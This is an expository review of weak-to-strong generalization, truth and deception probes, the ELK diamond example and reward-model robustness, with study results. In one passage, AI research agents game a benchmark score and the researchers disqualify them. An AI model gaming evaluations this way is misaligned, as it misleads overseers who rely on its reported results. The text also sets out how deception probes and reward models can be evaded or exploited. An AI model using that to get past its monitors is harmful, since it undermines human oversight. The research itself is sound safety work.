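For a teacher with 60% accuracy, a student with 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 50%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

PGR compares average accuracies, so it can hide errors on rare inputs, just as similarity scores can. Suppose 0.1% of the test items in this example are harmful plans written in dry prose. The ceiling model recognizes all of them, but the student copies its teacher's mistake on every one. If the student matches the ceiling on everything else, its accuracy is 89.9% and its PGR is 99.7%.

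### Language, chess and reward models

Burns and colleagues tested pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. The results differed considerably across the three kinds of task they used.

The language tasks came from 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of reviews, all converted to questions with two possible answers. Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. PGR was above 20% even for very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students. It rose with the size of both the teacher and the student, which is encouraging for the hope that more capable systems will be easier to train to use the right concept.

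Adding a confidence loss to the training objective raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the student only for matching the weak labels. The confidence loss also rewards it for being confident in its own predictions, including those that contradict the labels. It made smaller students slightly worse, and on some datasets it helped little or did harm, for instance when teacher and student were close in size. Training doesn't use the correct labels, so the method should help only if the student's predictions are right more often than the weak labels they contradict.

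In the chess task, models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. PGR was near zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when the teacher was not much smaller than the student. For a given teacher, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas it rose on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues got better results in chess when the weak model taught a slightly larger one, which then taught a larger one still. This method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

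For reward modelling, the researchers used OpenAI's data from training ChatGPT. The model had to predict which of two responses people had preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size. Training the student beforehand on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised the share recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It reached about 30–40% when the researchers also cheated by using correct labels to choose the best moment to stop training.

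The reward-model result matters most for the optimistic argument. Developers use reward models to train other systems, and predicting which response people prefer is much closer to a question about human values than solving a chess puzzle is. If the strong model already had a simple concept of what people want, faulty labels might have been enough to pick it out, but mostly they weren't. This isn't just because preferences are hard to predict, since the ceiling model faced the same difficulty. But the raters' preferences may not reflect a single concept, because people can prefer a response for its accuracy, tone or length. Burns and colleagues didn't explain why the language and reward-model results differed.

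### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student large enough to copy its teacher exactly would do so given unlimited data and training, and its PGR would be zero. So any gain over the teacher comes from the student's failure to copy the teacher's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues explain this by salience. A strong pretrained model may already represent the distinction the task requires, so the labels only have to indicate which of its concepts to use. Suppose a weak supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 30% of them wrong, with no pattern the strong model can detect. "Positive review" is still the simple concept that fits the labels best. If the supervisor instead labels every long review as positive, the strong model can learn that mistake, because it probably has a concept of length too.

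Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though all were trained to reproduce the teachers' labels. But students trained without the confidence loss agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they had copied some errors. On the reward-modelling task, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data.

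Fine-tuning a strong model on faulty labels can also make the right concept easier to find inside it, although finding it still requires correct labels. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the strong model's last layer with correct labels, and the probes averaged 72% accuracy. When they first fine-tuned the model on the weak labels and then trained a probe with correct ones, accuracy was 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

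*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a theory by Lang and colleagues that explains two ways a student can improve on its teacher's labels. In pseudolabel correction, the student gives the right answer on examples that the teacher labelled wrongly. In coverage expansion, it does well on examples that the teacher didn't label. For example, a teacher might label only the plainly positive and negative reviews, and the student might extend the concept to subtler ones.

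The teacher may also know things that the student does not. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the language tasks. Before fine-tuning, the strong students averaged 75.1%, while their fine-tuned teachers averaged 79.2%. The students reached 82.5% after training on the teachers' labels, and would have reached 86.3% with correct labels.

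Goel and colleagues then found that students correctly answered 72% of the questions that the ceiling model got right and the teacher got wrong. This fits the idea that training brings out knowledge already in the strong model. Students also correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passed on by the teacher. Some of the 42% may be luck, because two training runs of the same model would probably produce different answers to some borderline questions.

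### Limits set by the teacher and the objective

Yao and colleagues proved limits on how far a student can move from its teacher in either direction. They measure error by the average KL divergence from the true answers, and disagreement by the average KL divergence between teacher and student. Their lower limit is

student's error ≥ teacher's error − C · √disagreement

where C is a positive constant. The upper limit is the same with a plus sign. A student with a bad teacher can therefore do well only by disagreeing with it a lot, but training on the teacher's labels consists of reducing that disagreement. Cutting the disagreement to a quarter halves the largest possible improvement. Similar limits apply to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a student that closely imitates an overconfident teacher will be overconfident too.

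These limits show how much a student could improve, but don't show that it will. For that, Yao and colleagues build on a result by Charikar and colleagues about models that predict numbers. For squared error, under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where misfit is the student's remaining error on the teacher's labels after training. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student still misses the labels by 0.05, its error against the truth is at most 0.15. The reasoning is geometric. The student settles on the function closest to the labels among those it can express, and if the truth is one of those functions, moving from the labels to the nearest of them also moves towards the truth. The set of functions must be convex, so that a mixture of any two is also in the set. Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for a measure based on KL divergence, with an added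 assumption about the models' confidence.

The result makes precise the hope that a capable model will learn what its supervisors meant. The model must be able to express the intended concept but not the supervisors' mistakes. If it can express both, the misfit is zero and no improvement is guaranteed. A chatbot trained on a great deal of human writing could well represent both "harmful" and "what raters would call harmful".

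### Teachers and students on unfamiliar data

In the original experiments, teacher and student worked with examples from the same source. But human supervisors will sometimes have to judge cases unlike any they have seen, as a radiologist does when scans come from an unfamiliar machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) recreated this situation by having a teacher label a kind of data it had not trained on.

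The first experiment used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. AlexNet labelled photographs covering 19 kinds of image corruption, and a much stronger vision model learned from those labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the stronger model ended up less accurate than AlexNet. The next experiments tested distribution shifts that arise in practice.

| Pictures to label | Teacher | Student | Same model with correct labels |
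|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, familiar to the teacher | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife at new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from a new period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The student recovered about 61% of the gap on familiar pictures but an average of 1.8% on the three unfamiliar sets. The high figures in the last column show that the strong model could represent the right distinctions for wildlife and tissue, so the labels caused the failure.

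Their remedy, called RAVEN, uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each. The student first trains only on examples that all the teachers label alike, then adjusts the teachers' weights together with its own parameters. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, without access to correct labels. With three teachers, average PGR on the unfamiliar pictures rose from 1.8% to 16%, which still leaves most of the performance gap unrecovered. The initial filter would also keep examples that all the teachers mislabel in the same way.

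The damage was smaller on text. On reviews by unfamiliar customers, ordinary students recovered between 11% and 50% of the gap, depending on the models. In another test, teachers trained on preferences about helpfulness supervised students on harmlessness. These students recovered 22% of the gap, almost the same as the 23% recovered by students whose teachers were trained on harmlessness. However, the students with mismatched teachers had three times as many training examples, so the comparison may understate the damage.

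A student can also learn from a teacher's labels on familiar data and then be tested on unfamiliar data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried this with reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They used three collections of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, which differ in their prompts, response style and how people or models judged the responses. Each student learned from weak labels on one collection and was then tested on the other two about the same quality. The teachers were Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the students had 8 billion.

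Le and colleagues conclude that success on familiar data can hide failure on unfamiliar data. A Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.5 points on that data but by only 0.5 points on RAIL, an unfamiliar collection. On average, students trained in the ordinary way came within 1.0 point of the ceiling on familiar data but fell 6.4 points short of it on unfamiliar data.

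The paper's detailed results look better than its title suggests. Ordinary students still beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 pairings of a training collection with an unfamiliar test collection, by an average of 2.4 points. Only about 1.2 points of the 6.4-point shortfall were due to the weak labels. The rest remained when the strong model trained on correct labels from the training collection. The larger problem seems to be that a concept of "helpful" learned from one collection doesn't quite fit another, whoever provides the labels.

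The proposed remedy, representation anchoring, assumes that the strong model's original representations already contain features that are useful for judging responses in general, and that fine-tuning on one collection distorts them. During training, a penalty keeps the student's representation of each response close to that of a frozen copy of the pretrained model:

loss = mismatch with weak labels + λ · (distance from the original representation)²

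Anchoring raised a Llama student's gain over its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 1.5 to 8.2 points when the student was trained on HelpSteer3, another helpfulness dataset. Across all 24 pairings, the average gain rose from 2.4 to 3.4 points. Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. But even with anchoring, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 ended up 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic's data. The weakest of the three penalty strengths tested worked best.

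Anchoring helps at least a little, which is some support for the optimists because it suggests that pretraining gives a model a broader concept of a good response than the labels do. But Le and colleagues changed prompts, styles and judging standards at once, so they can't say which change caused the failures, and they don't claim that distorted representations were the only cause.

PGR becomes unreliable when the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is very small. In one Qwen experiment, the teacher was less than 0.1 points below the ceiling, so a student that beat the teacher by 0.8 points had a PGR of about 1,000%. Differences in accuracy are more informative in such cases.

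### Methods found by automated researchers

Faulty labels may leave much of the gap open, but better methods might close it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for such methods. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters taught a student with 4 billion to predict which chat responses people prefer. The test data included unfamiliar datasets.

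Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000. One of their methods searched the student's representations for a direction that gave consistent answers when the order of the two responses was swapped, then gave more weight to the weak labels that matched those answers. Another estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong on each example. Both methods use what the strong model already represents, which should help if the salience explanation is right.

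The 97% probably overstates what the methods would achieve elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. Some also found ways to game the score, which the researchers detected and disqualified. Applying the methods to new tasks is a fairer test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 94% at checking mathematics and 47% at checking code. The second-best reached 75% on mathematics but worsened results on code.

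Wen and colleagues also tested one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system. The method had a PGR of 78% on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it improved predictions of helpfulness preferences by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. It relies on the strong model's initial judgments of which response is better, and on this data those judgments were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that their prompting was poor, since it limited the model to a single-letter answer. If better prompting doesn't help, the result would suggest that even a large model has no existing concept that matches these preferences.

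### Differences between weak models and people

Burns and colleagues concede that their analogy may make the problem look easier than it is, in two respects.

A future model may imitate human errors more easily than today's strong models imitate weak models' errors. Nobody trains a large language model to predict a small one's mistakes, which may be why larger students were worse at copying their teachers' mistakes. But language models do train on vast amounts of human writing and are likely to become very good at predicting what people will say. Wentworth's worry that a learner will model its raters instead of their values still applies to such a model, despite the encouraging trend with size in the language experiments.

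Pretraining also shows the strong model examples of the knowledge that researchers later try to bring out. Many of the language tasks resemble questions that people have already discussed and answered online. A system that surpasses people would have knowledge that no human text contains, and faulty human labels might not bring out that knowledge as easily.

Burns and colleagues partly tested this with images. They trained DINO, a vision model pretrained on unlabelled pictures, on AlexNet's labels for photographs, and DINO did much better than AlexNet. So a student can outperform its teacher without having seen the answers during pretraining. But the task was to name familiar objects, and an unlabelled photograph of a dog contains more evidence about dogs than a plan for a chemical plant contains about what people would think of the plan.

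Replacing the weak model with people who know less than the strong model would improve the experiment. Burns and colleagues suggest having people with a third-grader's level of knowledge supervise the strongest current models. The labels would then contain human mistakes, so the experiment would show whether a model trained on human writing copies them.

### Mistakes that capable models share

AI models increasingly do part of the supervision by labelling training data and scoring other models' answers. How much a student model can learn from a teacher model depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong. If they miss different questions, the teacher's labels are right wherever the student is wrong. If they miss the same questions and give the same wrong answers, the teacher labels all of the student's errors as correct.

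Goel and colleagues measured this overlap with a score that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance, so if they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. For questions with more options, κ counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the models' probabilities as well as their final choices.

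In Goel and colleagues' 12 pairs of models, students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Part of this correlation arises because similar models also tend to have similar accuracy. When they controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation fell to −0.35. They note that they haven't shown causation, which would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

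They also compared 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Among models of similar accuracy from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | By chance |
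|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed with each other more, as did models with the same basic design. But pairs of more accurate models shared more errors even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design.

The comparison with chance exaggerates the overlap somewhat, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who miss a question often choose the same wrong answer too. An error in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share a mistake, and very accurate models would have a larger share of these among their apparent errors. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explained their trend and found that they explained only a little of it.

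Capable language models share mistakes, as did the Go programs that misjudged the same rings, so using one model to supervise another corrects fewer of them. When Goel and colleagues had models judge answers without an answer key, the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too.

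Both studies compare models with other models, but the original question was about human teachers. People may make different mistakes from models, in which case their labels would remain useful even as models become more alike. However, Goel and colleagues cite earlier work by Geirhos and others in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. If language models follow the same trend, human labels will correct fewer of the models' errors as the models improve.

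## Probes trained on easy cases and tested on hard ones

Weak-to-strong experiments retrain the whole student model on faulty labels. It takes less compute to leave the model unchanged and use a probe to read the answer from its representations. People could train a probe on statements they can check, such as "Paris is in France", and apply it to statements they can't, such as "this plant will never contaminate the river". If the model shares the human concept of truth and that concept holds on new inputs, the probe should keep working. Probes therefore test the third step of the optimistic argument quite directly.

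Most of these probes are linear. Researchers run labelled statements through the model and record the representation h of each one at a chosen layer, usually at the last word or punctuation mark. They subtract the average representation μ and look for weights w that make

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h − μ)))

close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights define a direction among the representations, often called a truth direction, and statements further along it get higher scores.

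The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but scores the false ones higher.

### Two readouts that fit the same labels

A probe can fit every label and still have learned something other than truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would make the camera show the diamond in place when it is gone. To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense represent this, so people would like to train a readout that answers "Is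 the diamond still there?"

Christiano and colleagues describe two readouts that training might produce. The direct translator converts the system's internal information into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doors lock and the thief leaves | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
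| The thief walks out with the diamond | Empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen |
| The thief clumsily tapes a photo over the lens | Obviously a photo | Stolen | Stolen |
| The thief swaps in a fake, in steps too complicated for people to follow | Diamond | Stolen | Safe |

People can label the first three cases correctly, and both readouts match those labels. The readouts differ only in the fourth case, where people need them most. Mistakes in the labels make training favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and miss five swaps, the direct translator disagrees with five of the labels, while the human simulator matches all of them.

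Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that training would find the direct translator, since the system already has the knowledge and only needs to translate it. But they wanted a method that works even in the worst case. The nonprofit where they worked, the Alignment Research Center, later held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge") discuss a proposal to reward readouts whose answers change when the system's internal state changes. A human simulator could also earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the video.

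A linear probe can read a simulation that the model already runs, such as a language model's prediction of what people would say. The probe itself is far too simple to simulate a person.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that can answer questions correctly but sometimes give wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. In the addition questions, for example, the labels for Bob mark a sum as true only if its first digit is one too high, so 23 + 14 = 47 is labeled true and 23 + 14 = 37 is labeled false.

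They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using prompts with Bob. Here too, a probe could fit the training data by learning either the truth or whatever the model is about to answer.

The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts scored 0.87, which served as the ceiling. The best type of probe therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the difficulty didn't change between training and testing. Results were better for more capable models, which is encouraging for the view that concepts hold up as models scale.

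Probes on middle layers mostly matched the truth, but those on later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that needs almost no labels. It searches for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The method recovered 54% of the gap when they trained it on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, so access to Bob's unlabelled hard ones didn't help.

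The experiment is easier than the diamond problem because a probe that followed Bob's rule would usually have failed on Alice's training questions, whereas the human simulator fits all its training data. So the results show that a probe can avoid copying a model's output, but not that it would avoid copying the beliefs of the people who supplied the labels. The fine-tuning also taught each model to answer correctly for Alice, which made it useful to keep computing the truth.

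### Easy training questions and hard test questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied the change in difficulty by itself. They trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, then calculated

share recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

where each term is accuracy on the hard questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions, or not at all. With Llama-2-70B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 2 family, the share was usually between 70% and 100% on school science, university subjects, trivia and arithmetic problems. The result held for linear probes as well as for other training methods. Hase and colleagues suggested that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by leading it to rely on a general representation of truth.

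The benefit was smaller when the easy and hard questions differed more in difficulty. When the researchers put example questions in the prompt instead of training a probe, eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap on university questions, and third-grade questions recovered 57%.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less favourable conclusion with a finer scale. They collected the answers of thousands of language models to six sets of questions and estimated each question's difficulty from

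P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

The researchers sorted each set of questions into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning helped less the further the test level was from the training level. Sometimes it made models worse than they were without it, and this could happen on easy questions after training on hard ones as well as the reverse.

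The two studies define "hard" differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, while Kordi and colleagues used model errors and found that the two kinds of measure barely correlate. The important questions for oversight are those that people find hard but the model can answer, because a probe can't extract knowledge that the model lacks. Human measures come closer to picking out those questions than model errors do.

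The training method may also explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned all of a model's parameters, sometimes on fewer than a hundred questions. This can damage abilities that training a probe would leave intact. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy problems helped with harder ones for every method tested except plain fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used.

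### Truth directions under negation, counting and new wording

Adding the word "not" to a statement can make a truth probe fail. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probes were nearly perfect on the first kind but had an AUROC near 0 on the second. They had learned something closer to whether the city and country go together, which matches truth in the first kind of statement and is the opposite of truth in the second. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe worked on both.

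Larger models seem to handle negation better. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics on which probes beat chance |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

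Any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, which is a low standard. Bao and colleagues also probed only one layer per model, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues studied a further-trained version of that model and found that the effects of truth and negation were still about equally strong at layer 12. Probes on a later layer might have scored higher, so the trend may partly reflect the choice of layer. More reassuringly, when Bao and colleagues tested probes on a copy of the model with random parameters, they scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes' success depended on what the model had learned in training.

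Probes generalize less well to harder reasoning than to negation. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The model therefore represented whether the longer statements were true, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones. The greater sentence length may also have contributed to the failure. The models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the probes used activations from before the models could write out any reasoning.

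Some probes transferred very well. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, probes trained on one-step sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 1.0 on simple statements about cities. Shared wording does not easily explain this result, so it is good evidence for a concept of truth that covers more than one subject.

Other studies have found that the directions separating a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones have little in common across tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that they were nearly perpendicular from one task to another. A probe trained on a mixture of the other tasks still transferred poorly to the one left out. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared such directions for school science, biology and common misconceptions in five models. The cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular,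 never exceeded 0.31.

A low cosine doesn't always mean poor transfer, because cosine weights all directions equally, including those along which the representations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a cosine that corrects for this, and it predicted probe transfer with an R² of at least 0.95. The paper proposes that some of a model's truth directions are general, some are specific to one domain, and others are in between. That would explain why some probes transfer widely while others fail badly. It would also mean that good results on several domains don't guarantee success on the next.

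Changes in format can also make probes less accurate. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that truth became harder to read from models' representations after superficial changes to how a statement was presented, across several model families and kinds of probe. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), probes worked quite well on short conversations that ended with a lie but very poorly on longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to think about truth and lies significantly improved the results. Asking a model to assess a statement may therefore make truth easier to read, which would help with oversight if the model cooperates.

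### Probes for deception

A deception probe is meant to detect whether a model is lying, rather than whether a statement is true. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that such probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. The probes reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% on versions trained to reason.

*Rift* (2026) tested probes on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the paper cautions that the probes may have learned the template that the lies shared. That seems quite likely given Boxo and colleagues' results with models of the same size, although those models wrote deceptive arguments instead of false facts.

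Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether probes trained on one kind of deception work on other kinds, using four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. In the first kind, the prompt told the model to answer factual questions falsely; in the second, the model played a character who deceives; and in the third, the model's answer contradicted what it seemed to believe. Probes for the first kind scored at least 0.998 on new examples of that kind, but most transfers to another kind were poor.

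| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts → role-play | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| False facts → contradicted belief | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Role-play → false facts | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Role-play → contradicted belief | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted belief → false facts | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Contradicted belief → role-play | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

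Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow. The table supports this only weakly, because the average rises from 0.53 to 0.58 over the first three sizes and drops to 0.42 at the largest. The table does show that size alone didn't produce a general deception direction in these models.

Probes with ordinary training also failed when the writing style changed. They did no better than chance when the 27-billion-parameter model wrote like a pirate or in Shakespearean English, for example. Probes trained on four styles scored about 0.98 on four others, so varied training data can fix this weakness. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* warns that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

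Kumar's data also raise doubts about what the successful probes detected. Of the supposedly deceptive answers about facts, 29–41% were correct despite the instruction to lie, and the probes flagged these as reliably as the real lies. The probes may have detected an intention to deceive, or only the instruction in the prompt. If they detected only the instruction, a monitor built on such a probe would miss a model that lied without being told to.

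### Answers that researchers must already know

Researchers can calculate these scores only if they know the right answers, so the test questions are hard by some measure but still have known answers. For this reason, Mallen and colleagues chose questions that people can answer. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems.

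Deception is harder to label than factual truth because the correct label also depends on what the model believes and intends. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or honesty. They consider several workarounds valuable but probably insufficient on their own.

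One partial solution is to use less knowledgeable supervisors, as Burns and colleagues suggested for weak-to-strong experiments, and have experts score the probe. This would reveal a probe that had learned the supervisors' beliefs but not one that had learned the experts' beliefs, because the experts write the answer key. Researchers can also use computers to supply answers that no person would know offhand, such as the results of long calculations, or wait to see whether predictions come true. Both methods would help separate truth from human opinion, but neither would show much about whether a model's concept of harm matches the human one, since people have to supply the answers for that test.

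## Reward models on inputs unlike their training data

There is no answer key for whether a reply is considerate or a plan is harmful, so developers collect people's judgments and train a reward model to predict them. They then often use its scores to train a second model, called the policy, to produce text that scores well. Unlike a probe, which is usually applied to text written without regard to it, a reward model scores text from a policy that keeps getting better at earning high scores. This puts its concept of a good answer under more direct optimization pressure than any other learned value concept in common use, and wherever that concept differs from the human one, the policy can learn to exploit the difference.

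### Training on pairs of responses

Annotators read a prompt and two responses, A and B, and choose the better one. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the model to minimize −log P for the choices annotators made. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The formula gives A an 82% chance of being preferred. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.20 and training changes the scores only a little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.70 and training pushes the scores the other way about 4.5 times as hard. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both would change nothing.

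An annotator may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the reward model learns only which response won. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on Anthropic's human preference data about helpful and harmless replies, and every model had an AUROC below 0.74. Adding four simple measurements raised the best result to 0.84: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. Reward models can therefore miss fairly simple predictors of human choices even on data similar to their training data.

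### New prompts and new topics

In RewardBench, an older and widely used test, a reward model picks the better of two responses, and the leading models get at least 95% right. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor in which about 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Models scored about 20 points lower on it on average. The unfamiliar prompts explain only part of the drop, because the new test also covers harder subjects and has four responses per prompt, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%.

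Larger reward models did better on it when other things were roughly equal.

| Reward models | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by Malik and colleagues on Llama 3.1 | 72.8% (8 billion parameters) | 76.1% (70 billion) |
| Skywork V2, built on Qwen3 | 75.5% (4 billion) | 78.4% (8 billion) |
| Skywork V2, built on Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 74.7% (3 billion) | 84.1% (8 billion) |

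But the model that scored 84.1% led the table, ahead of several with 70 billion parameters or more, so other factors can outweigh a large difference in size. One is the underlying language model, since reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama on mathematics. The preference data also matter. One collection helped most with safety and another with factual accuracy.

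The leading model also got 96.7% on safety, the subject closest to a concept of harm. This is only limited reassurance, because each safety item has one correct response, which declines the request, and three incorrect ones that comply. A reward model that simply favoured refusals would do well. Malik and colleagues were also deliberately cautious about cases where users might disagree on the right answer.

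A reward model's accuracy can fall to almost chance level when the topic is new. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics alone. Models of the standard type ranked 97% of new mathematical answers correctly but only 50.5% of chat responses and code, where guessing gives 50%, so they had not learned a general concept of a good answer. Standard models trained on general chat instead were 75% accurate on chat and 62% accurate on mathematics and code.

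### Reworded inputs

A change of wording should affect a reward model less than a change of topic, because the right answer stays the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters items from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that preserve either the meaning or the correct ranking. The changes include paraphrasing responses, adding typos, putting quotation marks around the text, and writing "# bad" after each line of a correct program.

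The original test had a flaw in its mathematics items, where the correct response always gave its answer in a box and the incorrect one always gave it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model had apparently been relying partly on the format, much as the chatbot's "harmful" pattern depended on wording.

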